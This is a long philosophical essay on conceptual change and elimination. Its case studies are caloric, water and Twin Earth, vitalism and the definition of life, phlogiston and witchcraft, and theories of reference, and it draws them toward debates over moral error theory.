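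In 1981 Larry Laudan used caloric to attack scientific realism, the view that a theory's success is good evidence that it is at least approximately true. He argued that many past theories explained and predicted well even though their central terms referred to nothing. If so, the success of a current theory is weak evidence that the things it describes exist.

Some realists replied that "caloric" referred to what physicists now call heat energy. *The Epistemological Status of Scientific Theories* objects that, by equally generous standards, "phlogiston" also referred to something. Chemists thought of phlogiston as the cause of combustion, so one could claim that they were referring to oxygen.

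Stathis Psillos concedes that "caloric" may have failed to refer but denies that this matters, because the term was not central to the theory. For Psillos, a term is central only if the theory was genuinely successful, its predictions and explanations could not do without the descriptions attached to the term, and its supporters believed that the term named a natural kind. He argues that caloric fails the last two conditions, and supports the claim about predictions with three cases:

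- The laws for measuring heat require only that heat is conserved in mixing and that substances have specific heats. Lavoisier and Laplace measured heat by the weight of ice it melted, a method that works whatever heat is.
- Laplace's correction to the speed of sound requires only that no heat enters or leaves the air during a compression.
- Carnot's theorems, as Rudolf Clausius noted in 1850, do not depend on the conservation of heat.

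Psillos quotes doubts expressed by Black, Lavoisier, Laplace and Carnot to show that supporters of the caloric theory were not committed to caloric. Kyle Stanford answers that these remarks are unrepresentative. Black rejected the theory that heat is motion as incoherent because of his own discovery of latent heat, and Lavoisier relied on caloric in his explanations for years. Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, argues that ordinary standards of historical scholarship can settle this dispute. But scientists can doubt something their derivations require, or believe in something their derivations don't need, so whether their predictions depended on caloric matters more than whether they believed in it.

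Chang (2002) argues in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents* that beliefs about the properties of material caloric were central to the theory's successes. One example is Laplace's work on the speed of sound. According to teaching notes from LSE, caloricists thought that compressing air released latent caloric, which could then warm the air, and Laplace inferred the heating in a sound wave from the nature of caloric. A modern physicist can explain the speed of sound without that step, but Laplace used it. In 1821 he also derived a formula for the pressure of a gas from the repulsion between caloric particles. Much less of that derivation remains once caloric is removed, which makes Psillos's position harder to defend.

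Votsis and Schurz propose a compromise. Caloricists explained expansion by saying that more heat means more repulsion, and so more volume. The modern explanation follows the same pattern, with pressure from molecular collisions in place of repulsion. Votsis and Schurz think that such patterns are all we can know about what we cannot observe. Chang would still object, because he denies that the survival of part of a theory shows that the part is true.

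Psillos seems right that many of the results can stand without caloric, and Chang seems right that scientists relied on it to reach them. But caloric's usefulness did not show that it existed. This weakens Railton's argument that injustice is real because it helps explain unrest. To answer Laudan, Railton would need to show that injustice explains unrest better than any account that leaves it out, such as one that mentions only hunger and people's beliefs about how others treat them.

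### A divided concept and a discarded substance

Caloric seems better described as eliminated than as split, because no single successor does what it was supposed to do. Energy is conserved but can cease to be heat, while entropy travels with heat but friction creates more of it, and neither is a substance. One could still argue that scientists split caloric too. Wang, in *Clausius' thermodynamics, the logical conclusion of the conceptual differentiation of caloric*, describes them as dividing it into energy, entropy and heat between about 1850 and 1865. Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, warns that dropping a word can hide continuity in a theory, and asks what physicists might now say if they had kept "caloric".

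Joyce's translation test supports this. If a people used one word to describe both fires and boiling water but denied that any fluid flowed out of them, translators would still render the word as "hot". They would not render it as "caloric", because Lavoisier introduced that term as the name of the fluid. The fluid was therefore essential to the concept of caloric, but only an optional explanation of hotness.

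A pessimist about value concepts therefore has to show that a false belief about harm or fairness is part of the concept itself, as the belief that heat is a fluid was part of the concept of caloric. An optimist should not expect a concept to survive undivided. Investigators split hotness into heat and temperature after finding cases in which measures that usually rise together did not. Melting ice, for example, takes in heat while the thermometer reading stays the same. Anyone who suspects that wellbeing is several things could look for similar cases.

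## Water and life

Between about 1770 and 1860, chemists gave up most of what earlier thinkers had believed about the nature of water, but none concluded that water did not exist. Biologists later stopped believing in a vital force but went on calling the same plants and animals alive. Unlike chemists, who had found an underlying nature for water, biologists still disagree about what makes something alive.

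### From element to compound

Aristotle counted water as one of four elements, along with earth, air and fire. Ancient theories also applied the word "water" to more things than we do now. Plato's *Timaeus* classes gold as a kind of water, because gold melts.

Many people thought water could turn into other things. In an experiment published in 1648, Jan Baptist van Helmont planted a 5-pound willow in 200 pounds of dried soil and gave it nothing but water. Five years later the tree weighed about 169 pounds and the soil had lost about two ounces. Van Helmont concluded that the new wood, bark and roots had come from water alone. He did not know that trees also take carbon dioxide from the air.

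Lavoisier tested the related belief that water turns into earth. He heated water in a sealed glass vessel for 101 days, and a solid residue appeared. The vessel had lost roughly the weight of the residue, so he concluded that the residue was glass the water had dissolved from the vessel.

In the early 1780s Henry Cavendish exploded hydrogen with oxygen and obtained water. He still believed in phlogiston and thought that both gases already contained water. Lavoisier concluded instead that water is a compound. To support this, he passed steam over red-hot iron, which took up the oxygen and left hydrogen.

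Chemists took much longer to work out water's formula. Water contains about eight grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen, but this ratio fits more than one formula. An oxygen atom would weigh eight times as much as a hydrogen atom if each molecule had one of each, or sixteen times as much if it had two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. John Dalton assumed the simpler formula, HO.

Joseph Gay-Lussac had meanwhile found that two volumes of hydrogen combine with one of oxygen to give two volumes of steam. In 1811 Amedeo Avogadro proposed that equal volumes of gas, at the same temperature and pressure, contain equal numbers of molecules. If so, two molecules of hydrogen and one of oxygen make two molecules of water. Each oxygen molecule must then divide in half, which gives

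2H₂ + O₂ → 2H₂O.

Most chemists accepted this only after 1860.

People had therefore been wrong to think that water was simple, that it could become earth and that gold was a form of it. None of these beliefs was non-negotiable by Joyce's test, since translators render Plato's *hydōr* as "water" even though he held some of them. For a similar reason, the philosopher Stephen Finlay uses water in an argument against moral error theory.

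### Twin Earth

If Plato believed such different things about water, why should we think he was talking about the same stuff? Putnam (1975) gives an influential answer in *The meaning of 'meaning'*. He imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like ours. The liquid in its lakes and rain looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it has a different, long chemical formula, which Putnam abbreviates as XYZ. The inhabitants speak English and call this liquid "water".

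In 1750 nobody on either planet knew any of the relevant chemistry. An English speaker on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts about what they called water. Putnam holds that the Earth speaker's word nevertheless applied only to H₂O, and the double's only to XYZ. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" means that water is whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, provided that this is also the same liquid as most of what other speakers call water.
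2. Two samples are the same liquid if they agree in their important physical properties.
3. These are normally the properties that explain how the liquid looks and behaves, and scientists may take a long time to find them.
4. So a visitor from Earth who called XYZ "water" in 1750 would have been mistaken, even though nobody could yet have detected the mistake.

On this account, the extension of "water" can stay the same while people's beliefs about water change completely.

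Putnam did not think that hidden structure always determines what a word applies to. The word "jade" applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have different compositions. If H₂O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, he says, there would have been two kinds of water. If lakes had held many liquids with no hidden structure in common, their observable features would have determined whether they counted as water.

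He also says that a property's importance depends on people's interests, and that someone who uses XYZ as water may sometimes call it water. This makes the original verdict less secure, because a thirsty visitor to Twin Earth has little interest in molecules. Putnam later distanced himself from essentialism, the view that a kind has some property that makes it what it is, and *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that he cannot support his judgement about Twin Earth without it.

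### What people count as water

Putnam was confident that ordinary speakers use words in this way. *Water Is Not H2O* (Malt, 1994) tested the claim in four experiments with 159 undergraduates, comparing which liquids people call water with how much H₂O they think those liquids contain. Students judged tea to be 91% H₂O and salt water only 83%, yet people normally call only the salt water "water". Neither the presence of H₂O nor its proportion accounted well for people's usage. A liquid's source, location and use also seemed to matter.

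These results count against the idea that people classify liquids by H₂O content alone. They are weaker evidence about Twin Earth, because tea and salt water are both mixtures, and Putnam allowed that "water" may mean the pure substance in one context and the contents of Lake Michigan in another. Malt also found signs of a strict sense of "water" alongside a broader one.

Tobia, Newman and Knobe ran a more direct test in *Water is and is not H2O*. They recruited 600 people online and gave each a story about water, gold or tigers on Twin Earth. In one version, the substance or animal resembled the familiar kind in every observable way but had a different inner nature. In the other, its observable features and inner nature both differed. Participants could say that it belonged to the familiar kind, that it did not, or that it did in one sense but ultimately, in another sense, did not.

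The researchers analysed answers from the 391 people who answered two comprehension questions correctly. When the liquid resembled water, only 25% chose Putnam's answer, that it was not water. Another 21% said that it was water, and 54% said that it was water in one sense but not in another. When the liquid did not look like water, 81% said that it was not water.

In a further experiment, 456 people rated how far they agreed that the Twin Earth item belonged to the kind. Some read about a university rule that students must receive water for a science test, and others about a town rule against unapproved pools of water. People agreed more when they had read the town's rule. The same effect appeared when 193 graduate students at elite universities judged whether genetically modified fish were salmon.

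Tobia and colleagues suggest that people have two criteria for water, one based on hidden causes and one on appearance. But in another experiment, 92 people read about an item that looked like the familiar kind, then rated separately whether there was a sense in which it is that kind and a sense in which it is not. Their average agreement on a seven-point scale was only 4.7 for "is" and 4.4 for "is not", just above the midpoint of 4. Some may have regarded the examples as borderline. Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä (2019), in *Reports from Twin Earth*, also found that speakers rely on both appearance and underlying nature, but that their judgements vary by degree with how closely a new sample resembles familiar ones. This fits a single graded standard at least as well as two separate ones.

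On either reading, the everyday concept of water kept a practical side alongside the chemical one. The two seldom conflict, because on Earth the stuff that looks and behaves like water is nearly always mostly H₂O. Researchers had earlier found the same two-sense pattern in concepts that involve values. For example, people say that a mother who cares for her children only to impress others is a mother in one sense but ultimately not in another.

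### Is water simply H₂O?

Putnam said that "water" applies to everything that consists of H₂O molecules, "or something like that". Philosophers of chemistry have objected that liquid water is more complicated. At 25 °C, roughly two in every billion molecules are split into ions. Hydrogen nuclei pass from one molecule to the next, and the weak bonds between neighbouring molecules break and re-form within about a trillionth of a second. Water's high boiling point depends on those bonds, so describing the liquid as a collection of separate molecules leaves out much of what explains its behaviour.

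Isotopes raise a different problem. *Is H20 a Liquid* (2023) notes that even "pure" water often contains small amounts of deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, and that people often count deuterium oxide, or "heavy water", as a kind of water. Yet heavy water freezes at nearly 4 °C, and mammals die if it replaces about half the water in their bodies. Joseph LaPorte has argued that before chemists discovered isotopes, people's use of "water" did not settle whether the word included heavy water. *Water is not H2O*, a philosophical essay with the same title as Malt's paper, questions the assumption that the everyday kind matches a chemical one.

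Robin Hendry has proposed a better definition of water as the substance that forms when H₂O molecules come together and interact. That substance includes the ions and the bonds between molecules. Chemists still had to decide whether some borderline cases count as water, but the central cases are clear.

### The vital force

Vitalists held that the laws of physics and chemistry cannot fully explain living things. Many added that organisms contain a special force or principle. Georg Stahl, the phlogiston chemist, thought that a soul directed the body and kept it from decaying. Others supposed that only a vital force could make the compounds found in plants and animals.

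The best-known evidence against this is Friedrich Wöhler's synthesis of urea, a substance in urine, in 1828. He made it from ammonium cyanate, without a kidney. But chemists at the time obtained cyanates from animal materials such as horn and blood, so a vitalist could say that the vital force had been there from the start. In 1845 Hermann Kolbe avoided this objection by making another compound, acetic acid, from materials that chemists could prepare from the elements. Historians now doubt that Wöhler's experiment converted many vitalists.

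Vitalists could still argue that organisms do things no mixture of chemicals can. Louis Pasteur thought that only living cells could ferment sugar into alcohol, but in 1897 Eduard Buchner ground up yeast, pressed out the juice and found that the juice alone fermented sugar. Max Rubner had meanwhile measured the heat given off by dogs and compared it with the energy in their food. The two figures agreed to within about one per cent, which made an additional source of energy unlikely.

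Hans Driesch had a stronger argument for vitalism. In 1891 he separated the two cells of a dividing sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a small but complete larva. He reasoned that no machine could be cut in half and yield two whole machines, so something non-mechanical must guide development. Biologists had no good reply until they learned that each cell carries a full set of genes and that neighbouring cells exchange chemical signals. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei put artificial RNA into an extract of broken bacteria and obtained the protein chain it specified. By then molecular biologists could explain heredity by ordinary chemistry, so vitalists could no longer appeal to it as a mystery.

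None of these experiments gave anyone reason to say that dogs and yeast were not alive. People had recognised living things by their growth, healing and reproduction, and all of these still happened. The vital force was meant to explain these facts, as caloric was meant to explain heat.

Belief in a vital force may nevertheless be deeply held. Kelemen and Carey (2007) write that an intuitive vitalist biology underlies people's concepts of living things. If they are right, a concept can survive the loss of a belief that is central to how people think with it.

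### Definitions and hard cases

Biologists no longer believe in a vital force, so they need another way to say what living things have in common. Many definitions mention metabolism, the chemical activity by which an organism maintains itself, or reproduction. A NASA panel in the 1990s favoured "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". Hard cases meet some of these criteria but not others.

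| Case | Maintains itself by metabolism | Reproduces | Evolves by natural selection | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus outside a cell | No | Only inside a host cell | Yes, over generations | Biologists disagree |
| Prion | No | Converts other proteins to its own shape | To some extent | Not alive |
| Dry seed | Barely | Not until it has grown | Its species does | Alive |
| Mule | Yes | No | No | Alive |
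| Fire | In a loose sense | Spreads | No | Not alive |

Fire takes in fuel and oxygen, gives off waste and starts new fires, so it is hard to exclude from a definition of life based on metabolism and reproduction. The evolutionary definition excludes fire more easily, because a fire passes on no lasting variations to the fires it starts. But prions, the misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease, are a difficult case for that definition. In 2010 Charles Weissmann's group reported that prions grown in the presence of a drug became resistant to it, which looks like natural selection. The definition also applies more naturally to populations than to a single sterile animal such as a mule.

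A seed can be almost inactive for centuries. In 2005, researchers in Israel germinated a date seed that was about 2,000 years old. One could count dormant seeds as alive by defining life as the capacity for metabolism, but a virus also has capacities that it exercises only in the right surroundings.

Depending on cells seems a weak reason to exclude viruses from life, since tapeworms also depend on other organisms. In 2025 Ryo Harada, Takuro Nakayama and colleagues described a microbe, *Sukunaarchaeum*, whose genome has only about 238,000 base pairs. It has genes for copying its DNA and making proteins, but almost none for metabolism. Some viruses have much larger genomes, although they lack the machinery for making proteins.

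### Whether life needs a definition

Edouard Machery argued in 2012 that scientists should stop trying to define life, whether they mean the folk concept or a scientific one. He argued that an attempt to define the folk concept will probably fail, because psychologists have good evidence that such concepts rarely consist of necessary and sufficient conditions. If scientists want a scientific definition, evolutionary biologists, molecular biologists and researchers in artificial life will each want a different one, and nothing will make one of them correct.

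Carol Cleland also opposes definitions, but for a more hopeful reason. In 2002 she and Christopher Chyba compared trying to define life with trying to define water before anyone had a theory of molecules. A list of observable features would have been little help, since alchemists called nitric acid *aqua fortis*, "strong water". Cleland argues that scientists need a general theory of living systems. They cannot easily build one yet, because all known life on Earth descends from a common ancestor and so amounts to a single example. In a 2019 book she recommends using tentative, revisable criteria to look for anomalies.

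Her comparison assumes that life has an underlying nature, as water does. Life might instead be more like jade, or have no shared structure beyond Earth. Carlos Mariscal and W. Ford Doolittle suggest treating "Life" as the name of one historical thing, the family descended from our common ancestor. This avoids the hard question of what makes something alive, but it excludes an animal that evolved independently on another planet, even if it closely resembled a dog.

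Leonardo Bich and Sara Green replied to Machery in 2018 that definitions can be useful working tools even if none is final. A test proposed by Leroy Cronin's group could likewise guide a search for life on other planets without defining life. The group counts the minimum number of joining steps needed to build a molecule, and reported in 2021 that only samples produced by living things contained molecules that needed more than about 15 steps. In 2024, however, Robert Hazen and colleagues calculated that some molecules formed without life exceed this threshold, so the test could wrongly indicate life.

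### Keeping a concept without a shared nature

People have kept the concept of life without agreeing on a definition. If people dropped concepts unless a deeper theory found one property that all the instances share, this disagreement should have made them doubt that anything is alive. Putnam's account predicts this outcome better, because it says that observable features determine what a concept applies to when the instances have no common structure. So it is a poor reason to expect people to abandon the concept of harm that a broken leg and a stolen wage share no physical property.

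Living things have more in common than harms do, though. Every known organism has cells, uses DNA and shares ancestors with the rest, which explains why the familiar examples are so alike. Borderline cases of life also cause few practical problems. Virologists can develop a vaccine without deciding whether the virus is alive, but a court sometimes has to decide whether a contract is unfair.

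## Phlogiston and witchcraft

Philosophers often pair phlogiston and witches as examples of eliminated concepts. *What is folk psychology?* (Stich and Ravenscroft, 1994) mentions the witches whom Inquisitors blamed for local catastrophes, then lists phlogiston and caloric as posits of mistaken theories. But almost nobody now believes in phlogiston, which was a chemists' concept, while hundreds of millions of people still believe in witchcraft, a folk concept.

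### What phlogiston explained

Georg Stahl's theory belonged to an old tradition which held that a few "principles" give other substances their properties. *The development of problems within the phlogiston theories, 1766–1791* (Blumenthal and Ladyman, 2017) lists his four principles as water and three kinds of earth. Phlogiston was the inflammable earth, which made things burn.

The theory gave a single explanation for processes that look quite different. Iron rusts, and many metals crumble into a powder, called a calx, when heated in air. Stahl held that the metal gives off phlogiston, as a burning log does, and leaves its calx behind. If so, putting phlogiston back should restore the metal. Smelters already turned calx into metal by heating it with charcoal, which leaves so little ash when it burns that it seemed to be nearly pure phlogiston. Stahl found that oil, resin or animal fat also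 turned the ash on molten tin back into metal.

Chemists also applied the theory to breathing, which they thought released phlogiston from the body. Stahl believed air could take up only a limited amount of phlogiston, which explained why a candle goes out in a sealed jar. He thought plants removed phlogiston from the atmosphere.

In his most famous experiment, Stahl made sulphur from vitriolic acid (now sulphuric acid) and charcoal. The acid doesn't burn but sulphur does, so he inferred that something flammable had passed from the charcoal to the acid. Blumenthal and Ladyman consider this inference rational for its time, though the evidence did not show that what passed was phlogiston. On the modern account, oxygen passes from the acid to the charcoal.

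### The gain in weight

When 100 grams of tin turns completely into calx, the calx weighs about 127 grams. This is hard to explain if the tin has only lost something. Chemists before Stahl knew that some metals gain weight this way, and in 1772 Guyton de Morveau showed that the effect was general.

Stahl suggested that a calx weighs more because it is denser, although Robert Boyle had already known that calces are less dense than metals. In 1764 a chemist named Chardenon proposed that phlogiston is naturally light and reduces the weight of whatever contains it. A critic replied that every astronomer who believed in universal gravitation would be against him. Guyton proposed that phlogiston is lighter than air, so that it buoys the metal up. This fails because, to offset 27 grams, the phlogiston in 100 grams of tin would have to displace at least 27 grams of air, or about 22 litres, but the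 tin takes up less than 14 millilitres.

A better answer was that the metal loses phlogiston and also absorbs something heavier. Richard Kirwan thought it absorbed water or "fixed air", now called carbon dioxide. But chemists could get fixed air only from a calx that contained carbon as an impurity, and Kirwan gave up phlogiston in 1791.

### Lavoisier's reversal

Lavoisier attributed the extra weight to the oxygen taken in. *Philip Ball argues that phlogiston was actually a pretty good idea* describes the older theory as the mirror image of Lavoisier's.

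| Observation | Phlogiston theory | Oxygen theory |
|---|---|---|
| Tin turns into calx | Tin releases phlogiston | Tin takes in oxygen |
| Charcoal turns calx into metal | Phlogiston passes from charcoal to calx | Oxygen passes from calx to charcoal |
| A candle goes out in a sealed jar | The air is full of phlogiston | Too little oxygen remains |
| A candle burns brilliantly in a gas from mercury calx | The gas holds little phlogiston, so it can absorb a lot | The gas is oxygen |

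Joseph Priestley discovered the gas in the last row. In the mid-1770s he heated mercury calx with a burning lens and called the gas it gave off "dephlogisticated air". The calx turned back into mercury without charcoal, which was hard to explain with Stahl's theory because nothing had supplied phlogiston.

In 1783 Priestley seemed to have found phlogiston. He heated lead calx in "inflammable air", now called hydrogen. The gas disappeared and the calx became lead, so he concluded that the calx had absorbed phlogiston. Lavoisier answered that oxygen from the calx must have joined the hydrogen to make water. Priestley had done the experiment over water, so he could easily have missed the small amount it produced. When he repeated it over mercury, he found the water.

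Even this did not settle the matter. Henry Cavendish proposed in 1784 that hydrogen is water with added phlogiston and oxygen is water without its phlogiston. When the two gases combine, the extra phlogiston in the hydrogen makes up for the lack in the oxygen, leaving plain water. On this view, a metal that turns into calx loses phlogiston and gains water, so it gets heavier. Cavendish thought it would be very hard to decide between the theories by experiment. Chang (2010), in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, finds no contradictions in this version, while Blumenthal and Ladyman say it had many internal inconsistencies.

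Lavoisier's theory had problems too. He thought that all acids contain oxygen, but hydrochloric acid contains only hydrogen and chlorine. He also thought the heat of a fire was caloric that oxygen gas gives up as it condenses, but gunpowder burns without outside air, using oxygen already in a solid. Chang concludes that it is hard to say which theory fitted the facts worse. If he is right, the gain in weight cannot fully explain why chemists abandoned phlogiston.

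### Why phlogiston stayed dead

Chang argues that chemists gave up phlogiston for oxygen more slowly and less completely than the usual account claims, which has nearly all of them doing so by about 1789. He cites Allchin's *Phlogiston After Oxygen* as evidence that many chemists accepted oxygen to explain weights but kept phlogiston to explain what we would now call energy. Humphry Davy, who was about ten when Lavoisier's textbook appeared, later considered several ways of reviving phlogiston, and until at least 1810 some chemists expected him to succeed.

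Chang credits Lavoisier's group with an effective campaign, but he thinks a broader change kept phlogiston from returning after Lavoisier's death. Chemists increasingly explained reactions as the rearrangement of stable units with fixed weights. This left little room for a principle that gives its own character to whatever contains it. Lavoisier's acid-forming oxygen and his caloric were also partly principles of this kind, and chemists later gave up both ideas. So phlogiston's survival depended partly on the kinds of explanation chemists would accept, as well as on how well it matched one rival theory.

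### What Priestley was talking about

Priestley said that dephlogisticated air supports burning better than common air. Was he wrong, since there is no phlogiston to remove? Philip Kitcher's answer, as Bishop and Stich (1998), in *The Flight to Reference*, explain it, is that different uses of the same words can refer in different ways:

1. Sometimes Priestley meant whatever fitted the description "air with the phlogiston removed". Nothing fits it, so the words referred to nothing.
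2. Sometimes he meant the stuff that he and his mice had just breathed. That stuff was oxygen, so the words referred to oxygen.
3. Sometimes a speaker just means what earlier speakers meant, and the reference then depends on how they first used the words.

Kitcher concludes that Priestley stated important new truths in flawed language. Bishop and Stich object that he infers the truth of Priestley's sentence from what its words referred to. Everyone agrees that a claim about a thing is true if the thing is as the claim describes it. But this supports Kitcher's inference only if he has correctly identified what connects words to things. On a rival theory, descriptions always determine what words refer to, and Priestley's sentence was not true. Bishop and Stich think Kitcher gives no argument that his own theory is correct.

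On Kitcher's approach, even the word "phlogiston" would have referred to hydrogen when Priestley pointed to his inflammable air in 1783 and called it phlogiston.

### Could chemists have kept it?

Hricko (2017), in *Scientific Rationality*, points out that several prominent phlogiston theorists identified phlogiston with hydrogen. He argues that eliminating phlogiston was rational, but so was keeping it. Hydrogen only partly matched the descriptions of phlogiston. Stahl thought metals and charcoal were rich in phlogiston, but a pure metal contains no hydrogen. If phlogiston were hydrogen, mixing hydrogen with vitriolic acid should also have produced sulphur, but Cavendish did not report testing this.

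Chang has argued that chemists dropped phlogiston too early and that science would have benefited from keeping it. In his 2012 book *Is Water H₂O?*, he suggests it might have led them sooner to electrons or chemical energy. Electrons fit surprisingly well. Metals shine and conduct electricity because some of their electrons move freely, and a metal that turns into calx gives up electrons to oxygen. Magnesium burns in chlorine, without oxygen, by giving electrons to the chlorine. Chemists call this oxidation too, and now often define oxidation as the loss of electrons. But every substance contains electrons, including calx. Chemical energy better explains the heat of a fire, but it belongs to the fuel and the oxygen together. As with caloric, no single thing explains everything phlogiston was meant to explain. Hricko doubts that keeping phlogiston would have brought the benefits Chang describes.

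Chemists could also have used "phlogiston" for the absence of oxygen. "Tin contains phlogiston" would then mean that tin can still combine with oxygen, and many of Stahl's sentences would be true. Joyce says that Stahl could not have saved his concept by identifying phlogiston with oxygen, because it was non-negotiable that phlogiston is a substance stored in bodies and released when they burn. An absence is not a substance, so identifying phlogiston with the absence of oxygen would not have saved the concept either.

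Chemists can't have dropped the word "phlogiston" only because it seemed to describe a lack of something, since people kept the word "cold" after learning that cold is only a lack of heat. One difference is that everyone needed a word for cold, whatever physicists thought about it, while phlogiston was useful mainly to chemists, who could now say the same things by talking about oxygen. Defining phlogiston as a lack of oxygen also wouldn't have worked, because gold contains no oxygen and still doesn't burn.

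One writer, James St John, did keep the word while changing the theory. In a passage of 1788 that Boantza and Gal quote, he accepts that the heat of a fire comes from the air, not the burning body, but insists that this matter of heat is "still phlogiston", whether people call it that, caloric or fire. He had given up part of what Joyce calls non-negotiable, which suggests that chemists had some choice about which beliefs to treat as essential.

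### Witches and the law

In early modern Europe, a witch was a person who harmed others by occult means, for example by making a child sick or ruining a harvest. Theologians and judges often added that the witch's power came from a pact with the devil. Other cultures don't always see witchcraft as purely harmful. *Witchcraft, Envy, and Norm Enforcement in Mauritius* reports that Mauritians mostly see it as harmful but believe that its practitioners can also heal or bring good fortune.

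The idea of a pact with the Devil made it easier to convict people. The criminal code that Charles V issued for the Holy Roman Empire in 1532 prescribed burning for harmful magic. An English law of 1604 made a pact with an evil spirit a capital crime even if nobody was harmed. Since nobody else could observe a pact, courts relied heavily on confessions. In many places they obtained these by torture, and tortured suspects named more suspects. Historians commonly estimate that European courts executed between 40,000 and 60,000 people for witchcraft, most of them women.

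Some scholars attacked the belief early. In 1563 the physician Johann Weyer argued that many accused women were ill or deluded. But judges often began by doubting the evidence rather than the existence of witches. After a panic in the Basque country, the Spanish inquisitor Alonso de Salazar Frías questioned about 1,800 people and found no proof of a single act of witchcraft. The Inquisition adopted stricter rules of evidence in 1614. Friedrich Spee, a Jesuit who had heard the confessions of condemned witches, did not deny that witches existed, but he wrote in 1631 that torture could make anyone confess.

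Governments later changed the law. A French edict of 1682 treated much magic as fraud, and in 1736 the British Parliament replaced the crime of witchcraft with the crime of pretending to have magical powers. In 1782 the Swiss canton of Glarus beheaded Anna Göldi in what is often called Europe's last execution for witchcraft, though the court officially convicted her of poisoning.

At that time doctors still could not explain most of the illnesses that people had blamed on witches. The germ theory of disease arrived about a century later. Educated Europeans had come to expect natural causes even where nobody had found them, but they had no detailed theory to replace witchcraft. This is a serious exception to the model in which people compare an old theory with a deeper one and drop whatever has no counterpart in the new one. It suggests that people might also drop a value concept because they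 lose confidence in the evidence for applying it.

### Why belief persists

In 1937 the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard published a study of the Azande of central Africa, who thought that witches carried a substance in their bodies that let them harm others. Joyce quotes Evans-Pritchard's conclusion that "witches, as the Azande conceive them, cannot exist".

One of Evans-Pritchard's examples helps explain how belief in witchcraft can survive alongside ordinary knowledge. Sometimes an old granary collapses on people sitting in its shade. The Azande knew that termites had eaten the supports, but they appealed to witchcraft to explain why it fell when those particular people were underneath. A better theory of termites would not answer that question. Many scientists would call the timing a coincidence, which dismisses the question without supplying another cause.

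Gershman (2022), in *Witchcraft beliefs around the world*, combined Pew Research Center surveys from 2008 to 2017 that covered more than 140,000 people in 95 countries and territories. Interviewers asked them all whether they believed in the evil eye or in people who can bring misfortune on others with spells and curses. Over 40% said yes, with national figures from 9% in Sweden to 90% in Tunisia. Gershman calculates that this amounts to nearly a billion adults.

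The total may be too low, because the surveys left out China and India and some people may hide the belief. It may also be too high, because the question mentions the evil eye, the idea that an envious look can cause harm, and some who said yes may not believe in witches. Wording can also change the result. In *Dementia Awareness Challenges in Sub-Saharan Africa*, a survey in Ghana, 45% of participants said they believed in witchcraft, but 57% said it worked and could cause harm.

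A newer survey by the Pew Research Center (2025) asked adults in 35 countries whether spells, curses or other magic can influence people's lives. In Ghana, 87% said yes, and the share was at least 70% in all four African countries surveyed. It was 56% in Mexico and 72% in Colombia. These figures are not evidence of a rise since Gershman's surveys, because the new question also covers magic that helps people.

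Education seems to make only a modest difference. Other things being equal, people with more than a secondary education were about seven or eight percentage points less likely to believe in witchcraft than those with primary schooling or less. Differences between countries are much larger, even between neighbours. Gershman told Newsweek that the share of believers was 80% in Tanzania but 24% in Kenya.

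He also found that belief in witchcraft is more common where courts and governments are weak. This fits an old idea in anthropology that fear of witches, and of being called one, keeps people from breaking local rules. His data show only a correlation, but if the idea is right, a concept can last because it is socially useful, even if it refers to nothing real. The survival of a value concept would then be poor evidence that the concept is sound.

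### Two kinds of elimination

Scientists can abandon a concept that the public keeps using. This hardly mattered for phlogiston, because few people outside chemistry had any use for the word. But the concept of a witch is still widely used, even though no modern medical theory includes witches. Likewise, even if every moral philosopher accepted Joyce's error theory, most people would probably go on calling things unfair, perhaps for centuries.

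People can also have a practical reason to stop applying a concept. Nobody died because chemists believed in phlogiston, but people who acted on a belief in witches tortured and killed their neighbours. Spee objected on these grounds, and someone who still believed in witches could agree with him. The harm gave judges a reason to demand much better evidence, although it did not show that witches were unreal. When judges did demand better evidence of witchcraft, they found none.

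Someone who wanted to drop the concept of harm for the same reason would need that concept, or something very like it, to say what was wrong with keeping it. It would be easier to argue this way against fairness, because a critic could say, without relying on the concept of fairness, that people's ideas about it lead to feuds and suffering.

The sick children and dead cattle that people blamed on witches were real. In the Ghanaian survey, about a quarter of participants linked swearing at others to witchcraft, but it can be a sign of dementia. A doctor who rejects witchcraft as the explanation can still treat the patient. Villagers who accused a neighbour of killing a child by witchcraft were wrong about the neighbour, but right that the child had died and that this was a terrible harm.

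## What decides whether a concept is kept

Chemists kept the concept of water and dropped the concept of phlogiston, although people had once been badly wrong about both. Some philosophers explain the difference with a theory of reference, an account of what connects words to the things they stand for. On this explanation, the difference may be that "water" always referred to something and "phlogiston" never did.

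### Descriptions and causes

Pinder (2016), in *Folk semantic intuitions, arguments from reference and eliminative materialism*, distinguishes two main kinds of theory of reference. On a description theory, a word refers to whatever fits the descriptions speakers associate with it, or comes close enough. On a causal theory, someone names a thing, and other people learn the name and pass it on. The word keeps referring to that thing, however mistaken later users are about it.

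A description theory implies, as expected, that witches don't exist, since nobody has the powers that judges attributed to them. It has more trouble explaining how Plato could refer to water, because so many of his beliefs about it were false. A causal theory explains this easily, since Plato and Lavoisier encountered the same substance.

But a causal theory can keep concepts that should be dropped. People in early modern Europe learned the word "witch" partly from neighbours who pointed out particular women. If pointing were enough to fix what the word refers to, those women would really have been witches. A defender can reasonably reply that speakers meant to name people with a special power, not just those particular women, but this brings a description back into the theory.

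### Lewis's near-enough rule

In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), David Lewis takes a middle position and explains it with a detective story. A detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, then gives a long account of them, with details such as that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields and Y set a bomb in the attic. The listeners know only what the detective has said about X, Y and Z. If they find that the account is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

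Lewis thinks that scientific theories introduce new terms in the same way. We can write the whole story as T(X, Y, Z). Replacing the names with variables gives "there are some x, y and z such that T(x, y, z)", which contains no new names. The names refer to the three things that make T true, if there is exactly one such trio.

Suppose the detective makes a small mistake, saying that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was 11:37. Strictly, the story is true of nobody, but Y still exists. So Lewis says that the names refer to the people who come closest to fitting the story, provided that they come close enough and no others fit equally well.

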